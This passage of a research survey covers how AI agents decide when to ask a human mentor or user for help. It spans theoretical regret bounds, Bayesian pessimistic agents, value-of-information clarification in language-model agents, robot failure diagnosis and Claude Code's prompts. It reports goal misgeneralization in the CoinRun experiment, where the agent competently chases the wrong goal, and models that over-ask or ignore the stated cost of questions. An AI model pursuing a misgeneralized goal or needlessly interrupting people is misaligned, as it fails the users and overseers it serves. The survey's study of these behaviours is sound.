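If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries very little risk, but there are many of them. Suppose L is 1 and an agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. With about 32,000 sections, it has no information in at least 97% of them. It takes the wrong action about 484,000 times, at an average risk of roughly 1 in 126,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%. With 10,000 queries in 100 million rounds and a million sections, that chance falls to about 4 in a million.

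The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If there were a million sections and a million rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### Mentors whose rule can be learned

The mentor in this proof follows a rule with no pattern, so an agent can learn it only by asking about every section. The positive result covers mentors with more orderly rules. The agent must know a family of policies that contains the mentor's, and the family must meet one of two conditions, each based on a standard measure of how hard a family is to learn.

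One condition is that the Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each input based on what has happened so far. If it is finite, the agent can handle any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an opponent.

Some very simple families fail this test. One is the family of rules of the form "refer the patient if the spot is larger than c", where c could be any size. An opponent can present a spot whose size is in the middle of the range where c might lie, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat this with the half that remains. The opponent can therefore force mistakes forever, using the same halving that made questions efficient when the learner chose which temperatures to ask about.

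The other condition is a finite VC dimension together with smoothed inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of actions. For the referral rules it is 1, because either answer is possible for a single spot, but no rule refers the smaller of two spots and not the larger. Smoothing means that the opponent chooses a probability distribution from which the input is drawn, instead of choosing the exact input. No group of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. If σ is 0.1, a spot has at most a 10% chance of falling within any given 1% of the size range, so the opponent can't keep choosing spots right at the size where the rule's answer changes.

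Researchers already knew that a learner can succeed under either condition when no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues proved that it can also succeed when mistakes are catastrophic, if it can ask for help and local generalization holds. They left open whether every family with a finite VC dimension remains learnable when an opponent can choose the exact inputs.

### When the nearest answer is too far away

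The algorithm first replaces the family of policies with a finite list that approximates it closely, and gives every policy on the list the same weight. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor whatever the input is. It then reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action that policy proposes.
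3. It looks through its stored answers for cases in which the mentor chose the same action. If even the nearest is further away than a set distance, the agent queries the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If a stored case is near enough, the agent takes the proposed action without asking.

In an invented example, an agent decides whether patients with a spot on an X-ray should have a biopsy or come back in a year. The mentor has chosen "come back" for a 3 mm spot and "biopsy" for an 8 mm spot. The set distance is 0.3 mm, so the agent acts without asking only if the mentor chose the same action for a spot within 0.3 mm of the new one. If the policy proposes "come back" for a 3.1 mm spot, the agent goes ahead, because the mentor gave that answer for a spot only 0.1 mm smaller. If a 5.2 mm spot arrives, the agent asks, because the nearest stored answer is for a spot 2.2 mm away in size. The agent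 would also ask if the policy proposed a biopsy for the 3.1 mm spot, because the mentor's only biopsy answer was for a spot 4.9 mm larger.

The agent learns the mentor's rule from the random questions, which resemble Christiano's coin, and this limits how often it is wrong. The distance check limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, an unassisted action in the example adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

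With one measurement, a million rounds and L equal to 1, the algorithm's settings allow roughly 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%. The agent asks at random in a tenth of the rounds, or 100,000 times, and the distance check adds roughly 10,000 questions. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they only indicate scale.

### How slowly the questions decline

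In full, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

and the expected number of queries is at most a constant times

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

where d is the Littlestone or VC dimension and D is the greatest distance between two inputs. Under the Littlestone condition σ drops out.

The number of measurements, n, matters most. The table shows the share of rounds in which the agent asks, calculated from the power of T alone.

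| Measurements per situation | Share asked in a million rounds | Share asked in a trillion rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1 million |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 10⁴² |

An agent that needs ten numbers to describe its situation will in practice never become independent of its mentor, because each added number allows more situations unlike any the mentor has dealt with.

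For the same reason, pooling helps much only when situations are very simple. Suppose that 1,000 deployments work for a million rounds each, share every answer at once, and should all follow the same mentor's rule. They are then mathematically equivalent to a single agent with a billion rounds. If one measurement describes each situation, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls from 10% to about 3%, but with ten measurements it falls only from 72% to 61%. The regret would also cover the chance of a catastrophe in any of the 1,000 deployments, and keeping that chance low is harder than keeping each deployment safe.

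### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless, like a car that stays parked. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can.

A choice between two actions illustrates the difficulty. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. Some earlier work judged an agent only by how well it did from wherever it had ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there would do better. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent in the same place, lets each follow its own path, and compares their total rewards.

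The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. Since the agent's behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe, the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. A catastrophe could mean entering any group of situations that the mentor would probably have avoided. An agent that is safe under all these definitions must reach much the same situations as the mentor, and so must earn nearly the same reward. The loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem, if that regret is computed by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them.

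The new version also asks fewer questions but has a higher risk of catastrophe. With one measurement and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks about 32,000 times instead of 100,000, while the extra chance of catastrophe rises from about 1% to about 3%. With many measurements, it still asks in most rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because approximating the family of policies takes so much computing. They expect that giving the agent existing examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover every kind of situation.

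### The Bayesian alternatives

Earlier researchers used Bayesian agents, which reason about unfamiliar situations without measuring distances. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. It asks for help when the hypotheses it still considers plausible disagree in a way that matters.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has hypotheses about how the world works. The agent considers just enough of the most probable hypotheses to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those hypotheses. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks when, under those two hypotheses, following the mentor would earn more than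 its own plan's worst-case reward by more than a random margin. It also asks when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its probability of asking goes to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event, and nobody has to specify the event. For any disaster of limited complexity, the agent's list includes a world that is identical to the real one until the disaster happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until the disaster happens, no evidence can count against that world. If the agent still takes it seriously, any plan that leads to the disaster has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks.

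This can require extreme pessimism. If the agent initially gives the real world a probability of one in a million, it has to consider the worst case across possible worlds that make up 99.999999% of its belief to guarantee a risk of at most 1%. The real world must also be on the agent's list of possible worlds, and working with a list that long is far beyond any computer. The results about reward and asking hold only in the long run, and they don't specify how long that is.

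*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) addresses a much smaller problem, with a finite number of situations, actions and hypotheses. It assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis and follows the best plan for it for a while, but hands over to the adviser if any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take the planned action. Since the adviser avoids destructive actions, an action that passes this test is safe under every remaining hypothesis.

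Kosoy's agent can learn to do much better than its adviser. For example, if every action were safe, an adviser who chose at random would be good enough. The number of times the agent asks grows only with the fourth root of the number of rounds it plans ahead, which is about 32 for a million rounds. But this root is multiplied by other factors, including the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5.

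*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops rewards and has the agent imitate a person. The agent's hypotheses predict what the person would do. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If one leading hypothesis gives two actions 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 50% each, the agent takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 30%, and asks the remaining 20%.

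They proved that asking becomes rare and that events which would be very unlikely with the person in charge also stay unlikely with the imitator, although the limit on their probability is much looser. In their simulated example, the imitator learned how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

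The agent did much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the agent's asking probabilities, and with this example's settings and equal initial weights the limit is about 10⁵⁰, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the agent asked at every step. Guarantees that cover every possible case can be very loose for an ordinary one, and the same may be true of the rates that Plaut and colleagues proved.

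The 2024 paper avoids Bayesian reasoning because a Bayesian agent would need a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, and a practical way to update its beliefs. The paper's own agent must similarly know a family of policies that includes the mentor's, but this requirement is easier to meet because describing how a doctor might decide is simpler than describing everything that might happen to a patient.

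### What the mentor and the developer must supply

The catastrophe theorems compare the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor is safe in 99.99% of rounds, its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is 37%, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

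The mentor must also follow the same fixed rule in every round. A person who gets tired or changes their mind violates this requirement, as does a control room whose staff would handle the same case differently. Several advisers can stand in for the mentor only if they all give the same answers. This seriously limits pooling, since a developer with a thousand deployments is unlikely to rely on one person.

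The proof applies only if the family of policies includes the mentor's actual rule. A wider family is more likely to include it, but usually has a higher dimension d, which raises the limits on both regret and questions.

The model does not specify how bad it is to ask a question. The agent never works out the value of information, and the proofs count questions and catastrophes separately. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues say they could have combined the two, but that it was unclear how to weigh one against the other. With one measurement and a million rounds, stricter settings could cut the extra chance of catastrophe from about 1% to about 0.01%, but the agent would ask roughly 300,000 more questions. By that rough arithmetic, which again leaves out constants and logarithms, the change is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least as bad as 30 million questions.

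### CoinRun: asking after the mistake

The agent must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, and the proofs assume that it measures distances perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a trained agent recognises unfamiliar situations in practice.

The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked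 for help.

The researchers tried five signals of uncertainty, all based on the scores or probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. Two were a low score and a low probability for its best option, two were the same measures for the option it had picked, and the fifth was probabilities that were too evenly spread. The agent asked for help when a signal crossed a threshold, which the researchers set from the training levels. A threshold that would have flagged 20% of steps in training led the agent to ask in about 20% of steps in the test. The researchers compared the methods at every rate of asking because, like the theorists, they had no general way to measure the burden of a question.

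All five signals helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed since training. In a game, the mentor can send the character back after a late request, but the theorems concern mistakes that nobody can undo.

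Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal data looks like and flags anything unusual. They applied it to the raw picture and to the agent's internal representation of the picture. Both versions beat the five signals, the raw-picture version only barely, but neither beat an agent that asked at random. Random questions were spread over the whole level, so the mentor often took over before the agent had gone wrong.

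The team got much better timing by training another system on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should take over. Working from the raw picture, this system asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With its guidance, the agent and mentor together did better than the mentor alone. A second version, which could see only the agent's internal representation, asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representation probably did not include the coin. In training, running right had always been enough, so the agent did not need to detect the coin.

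This is a direct problem for local generalization. A level with the coin in the middle could look the same as one with the coin at the end by the agent's own measure of similarity, so a distance check based on that measure would not prompt it to ask the mentor. The 2024 theorem does not require the agent to know a full description of its situation, but it does require a distance measure that reflects dangerous differences, which training for reward alone may discard.

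Several of the same researchers went on to test the problem beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including simple mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. This time, the researchers penalized each step under the expert's control by a fraction of the expert's average reward per step, and they scored every method over a range of fractions from low to high. At the top of the range, the penalties would cancel out the reward of an agent that always asked for help.

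No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. To choose that probability and the other methods' thresholds without consulting the expert, the team had a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help, and kept the settings that worked best. Choosing the settings under the real test conditions instead made little difference in most environments.

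The weakness was in the rules for deciding when to ask, most of which compared a single number with a threshold. When Danesh and colleagues instead trained a neural network on the test conditions to make this decision, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A developer could train such a network only after deployment, once the agent had met the new conditions with an expert there to help. The team also used trained programs or fixed rules as experts and counted every step of help equally, although a person's time can be much more valuable at some moments than at others.

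## Language-model agents that calculate whether a question is worth asking

Most of the rules that Danesh and colleagues tested compared one number with a threshold, without calculating what an answer would change. A language model can provide much of what is needed to calculate this. It can write a question in plain words, predict how different users would reply, and estimate how likely each interpretation of a request is. In 2026 several research groups built agents that calculate what an answer would change before they interrupt anyone.

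### Estimating the value of a question

The agent that Dong and colleagues built goes through these steps before each move:

1. The language model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user who wanted each of those things would reply. Combined with the probabilities from step 1, this gives the chance of each answer.
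4. The agent adds each possible answer to the conversation as if the user had given it, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
5. From these figures, the agent calculates each question's value of information and subtracts the cost of asking it.
6. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the one with the highest. Otherwise it acts.

The method needs no training and no threshold, but someone has to state how good each outcome would be, and the agent must choose from a known list of actions. The questions have to be closed-ended, because the agent can't average over an unlimited number of replies. The model's probabilities also have to be roughly right.

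Dong and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals. In a medical version, it had to pick one of 15 diseases, and a right answer scored 10 instead of 1. A third task was to predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five earlier choices. The fourth was to buy a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

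The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when to ask, and to ask until the model's confidence reached a set level. The researchers tried several settings for the number of questions and the confidence level. The new method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions.

Two games illustrate how the agent gains by adjusting the number of questions to the stakes. When guessing an animal, it stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, and was correct. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, the 90% rule would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The agent asked 13 questions and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

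The method did worst when questions carried a high penalty. The table shows Gemini's combined results on the animal and medical games. The published figures match the total score from ten animal games and one medical case, so a perfect score without asking any questions would be 20.

| Cost of a question | Best alternative | Score of the alternative | Score of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
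| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The largest gain, 1.36, comes from the middle of this range, although Dong and colleagues describe it as coming from a high-cost setting. At the two highest costs the method lost by 0.90 and 0.96. A score below zero means that the agent's questions cost more than it gained from them. An agent with accurate probabilities would not do that on average, because it would ask only when it expected the gain to exceed the cost. Looking just one question ahead can't explain the loss, since that makes an agent ask too little. The most likely cause is that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

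### Open questions, and users who can correct the agent

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an agent that doesn't need users to give multiple-choice answers, which people rarely do. REVOIR lists several intentions the user might have, in ordinary language, and has a model score how well each fits the conversation. To value an open question, it picks an intention at random, favouring those with higher scores, simulates the reply of a user who had it, and updates the list.

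REVOIR also allows for the user correcting a wrong attempt without being asked. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what the user wants, and that answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort while correcting a mistake takes 1.5. Asking always takes 1 unit. Acting takes 1.5 units in 30% of cases, or 0.45 on average, so the agent should go ahead. It should ask only if a wrong attempt does further harm equivalent to more than about 1.8 units. An agent can therefore draft an email without asking in many cases where it should ask before sending one.

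In a test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR often calculated that asking had no advantage over answering and being corrected. In a household-planning test without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort. A language model played the user in all of these tests, so the reduction in questions depends on how closely that model resembles real people.

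Agents that use software tools can get their list of what the user might want from the tool itself. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each tool has a fixed set of fields, many with a limited number of permitted values. Suppose a user with four subscriptions writes "cancel my subscription", and the tool can either pause or end a subscription. There are eight possible commands, so a guess is right one time in eight. The agent should first ask which subscription the user means, because knowing that raises the chance to one in two, while knowing whether to pause or end it raises the chance only to one in four.

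With GPT-4o, this agent carried out 59.7% of the steps in ambiguous requests correctly, compared with 55.7% for the best alternative, and asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56. But it also asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. One reason may be that the method applies no penalty to the first question about a field and a growing penalty to each later question about the same field. The formula also treats every wrong command as equally bad. The method is therefore better at picking the most useful question than at deciding whether to ask one at all.

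### Robots that ignored the price of a question

These agents estimate their own chance of being right. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, measured that chance instead. They simulated a robot arm that picks up and carries objects. They made it fail on purpose, for example by weakening its grip or making the object heavier, so they knew the true cause of every failure. The robot can make the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or first ask a person what went wrong.

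A correct repair costs 1, the same as one retry. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot must then carry out the correct one, which brings the total to 11. A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, then

expected cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

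expected cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The 0.15 term is there because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. A robot that is right 40% of the time expects to pay 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, and it should act. The two are equal at about 59%, and this break-even point moves with the price of a question:

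| Price of a question | Ask if the robot's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

At a price of 10, even a robot that is always wrong does better to act, at a cost of 11 instead of 13.

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, which saw frames from the robot's camera. The two models they studied most closely were correct about 32% of the time on dropped objects. These models should have asked only when the penalty for asking was below about 5.3.

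None of the six models adjusted well to the price of asking a question. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked about every failure at every price from 1 to 10. InternVL3 asked less often as the price rose, but its rate fell only from 97% to 77%. Llama 3.2 asked in 19–29% of cases, which added about 5 to its cost per failure at the lowest price. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% to 89% of cases, depending on how the prompt described the decision, but its rate did not follow the price.

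The models' confidence scores were uninformative. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 for every dropped object, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. That answer often depended on the prompt's layout. Qwen2.5-VL chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when it was the last option listed, but for only 3–6% of them when it was the first. Larger models may behave more sensibly, but a developer can't assume that stating a price in the prompt has any effect.

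Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. They measured accuracy on only 25 failures of each type, so the break-even price for these models could be anywhere from 4.6 to 6.6. Pooled records from a fleet of robots could narrow that range.

The value of a question also depends on whether the robot understands the reply. When the person named the cause in the words used in the robot's list of options, the four models with enough data ended up right 70–81% of the time. When the reply gave the same information as a bystander might, for example "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano, but stayed roughly the same for the other two.

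Sometimes the robot could consult its own sensors at a lower penalty than asking a person. A simple classifier could identify the cause of a dropped object 98.6% of the time from the force sensors in the arm, compared with 54.5% for the best image classifier. Four of the six language models did better than always guessing the most common cause once they received the force readings as ten lines of text. If the penalty for reading the sensors is 0.5, reading them becomes the best choice for four of the six models when the penalty for a question is 6 or more.

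### Searching the records before asking

A software agent often has a similar alternative, because the answer may be in old emails, orders or code. In the model by Wang and colleagues, p is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

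The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that k searches have missed it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, whether or not the answer is there. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. This chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

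How long the agent should search depends on the penalty for notifying the person. In one example with these probabilities, the penalties are 0.1 for a search, 1 for each period of delay, and 1 for an answer from the person. The person is available in half of all periods, and the agent has nothing else to do.

| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before the agent should ask |
|---|---|
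| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent should keep searching while the person is away, until five searches have failed. This limit is the same however much the notification burdens the person, because it has already been sent. If a search succeeds before the person replies, it still saves their time and the rest of the wait.

Other work can tip the balance towards asking early. Take a case in which one search settles whether the records contain the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, and notifying the person costs 1. The other costs stay the same, and the expected totals are as follows:

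| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to that of asking at once, because a search takes up a period in which the agent could have worked. The best choice therefore switches from searching to asking, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A developer who judges agents by how few questions they ask would count this as a failure, even though asking at once now has the lower total cost.

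In this model, pooled supervision would change p. If stored answers from other deployments raised p from 50% to 90%, the expected cost for an agent with nothing else to do would fall from 3.1 to 1.5, and the agent would need the person in 10% of cases instead of 50%. But in the model every answer a search finds is correct, and an answer from another organisation may not be.

### Several agents that share one person

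Wang and colleagues use an example with three tasks to prove that no ranking made agent by agent is optimal. Task A loses 4 for each period of delay, and its answer has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B loses 1 per period, and its answer has a 10% chance of being there. Task C loses 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its answer. The person is always available and answers one question per period.

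If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for an expected total of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. The best order changes, even though A and B are the same as before, because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person answers B, which would free the person for C one period sooner. A score based only on each task's own details would rank A and B the same way in both situations, so it would be wrong in one of them.

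An exact solution for many tasks takes too much computing, because the number of situations grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it from smaller problems. It first finds the lowest expected cost of each task if it had the person to itself, Vᵢ, and of each pair of tasks if the two shared the person, Vᵢⱼ. The difference

Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

is what the two tasks lose by sharing, which Wang and colleagues call the pairwise price of shared attention. If both tasks can only wait for a person who is available half the time, and delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, the cheaper task goes second and waits two extra periods on average. The price is then 2.

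The policy estimates the cost of a group of tasks by adding up the cost of each task and the cost assigned to each pair of tasks. In each period, it compares the possible plans, which specify who searches, who works, who asks and whom the person answers. It picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

Wang and colleagues proved that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack an answer. When no search can succeed, so the person must answer everything, the policy is within a factor of two of optimal. They have no general guarantee for when searches can still succeed. They offer only a test for individual cases, which takes about as much computation as finding the exact solution.

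The policy did much better than these limits in tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was never more than 1.87% above. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

Very little of this saving came from coordination. A policy that weighed searching against asking for each task separately, ignoring the queue for the person, cost only about 1.1% more on average. Coordination matters more as the queue grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12%. It can also do slightly worse than the simpler policy if the estimates are wrong, as happened when the researchers made the person seem less available than they were.

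The team repeated the comparison with agents built on an OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each of four agents had to choose a supplier without knowing the longest delivery time the manager would accept. The agents made no mistakes, so the costs differed only because of who asked and when. Coordination saved 11% when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, although the saving varied widely across the ten groups of tasks. In the other three settings, it saved 2.5% or less.

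The model also never allows an agent to go ahead on a guess, which rules out the choice that Dong and colleagues studied. This restriction suits a purchase that the company can't return. For a draft report, though, an agent that guessed and redid the work when necessary might need the manager much less.

### How long an answer stays useful

Wang and colleagues assume that the other work will still be useful whatever the person replies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly an answer loses its value when the work does depend on it. The researchers removed a detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the task's usual number of steps. The agents could not ask for it. The experiment covered 84 incomplete tasks and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

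The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs. Instructions with a missing goal leave out what the agent should produce, and those with a missing input leave out which data it should use.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
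|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the short tasks, the agent had to learn the goal almost immediately. When it learned the goal 30% of the way through, its success rate dropped to 50%. An answer about the input helped less at first but lost its value more gradually.

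The results from Gulati and colleagues only partly support the claim in their summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On the program repairs, a goal supplied after 90% of the steps still raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo a series of tool actions. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which is why some later answers appear to help more than earlier ones. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, the agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference.

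The researchers also ran 300 sessions on the company tasks in which three of the models could ask whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, the questions came early enough to clarify an input but too late to clarify a goal. A rule that values a question only by how uncertain the agent is does not account for this timing, because the agent may be just as uncertain at step 30 as at step 2, when an answer could still have prevented wasted work.

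### Training a model to ask

Simulating replies to every candidate question takes many model calls, so a developer may prefer to train the model to recognise when to ask. Suri and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 examples in which the model had to ask a question, use a tool, answer directly or decline. They multiplied the reward for using a tool by the agent's certainty about the right command, and the reward for asking by one minus that certainty. If the certainty is 0.9, a correct command receives 90% of the full reward and a question receives 10%.

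Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with three billion parameters, and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with seven billion. The larger model reached only 45.1% with an ordinary reward that ignored certainty. These figures are from the best of three training runs. The test covers single decisions, not long tasks in which an early question can save later work.

Other groups reward questions according to how much uncertainty they remove. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that, without this reward, models tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little. *CLAIM* (2026) combines a statistical measure of uncertainty with a language model's judgement of whether a request is ambiguous, because neither was reliable enough alone. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's decisions about when to ask, especially for the most uncertain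 requests.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that a measure of uncertainty doesn't reflect whether the answer would improve the outcome. A model rewarded based on uncertainty alone could learn to ask whether a traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat even when only one seat is left.

Training may not always be necessary. The coding system in *Ask or Assume?* (2026) uses one agent to spot missing information and another to write the code. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

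Training can also teach a model to ask too much, as happened with one of Cursor's coding models. It also usually treats every user's time as equally valuable, so a surgeon between operations and a hobbyist at home would get the same number of questions. The robot experiments suggest that telling the model whose time is more valuable may not change that.

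## Claude Code: when a deployed coding agent stops to ask

Most of the agents in these experiments ask simulated users, who never get bored or stop reading. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupts real people while they work. Sometimes the model asks a question, such as which of two designs the user prefers. At other times the product stops the model and shows a permission prompt, because the original settings required the user to approve each action. Users often change the outcome when Claude shows them a plan, but hardly ever when they see a permission prompt.

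### How Anthropic measured it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, divides 500,000 interactive sessions into turns to compare Claude's questions with users' interruptions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

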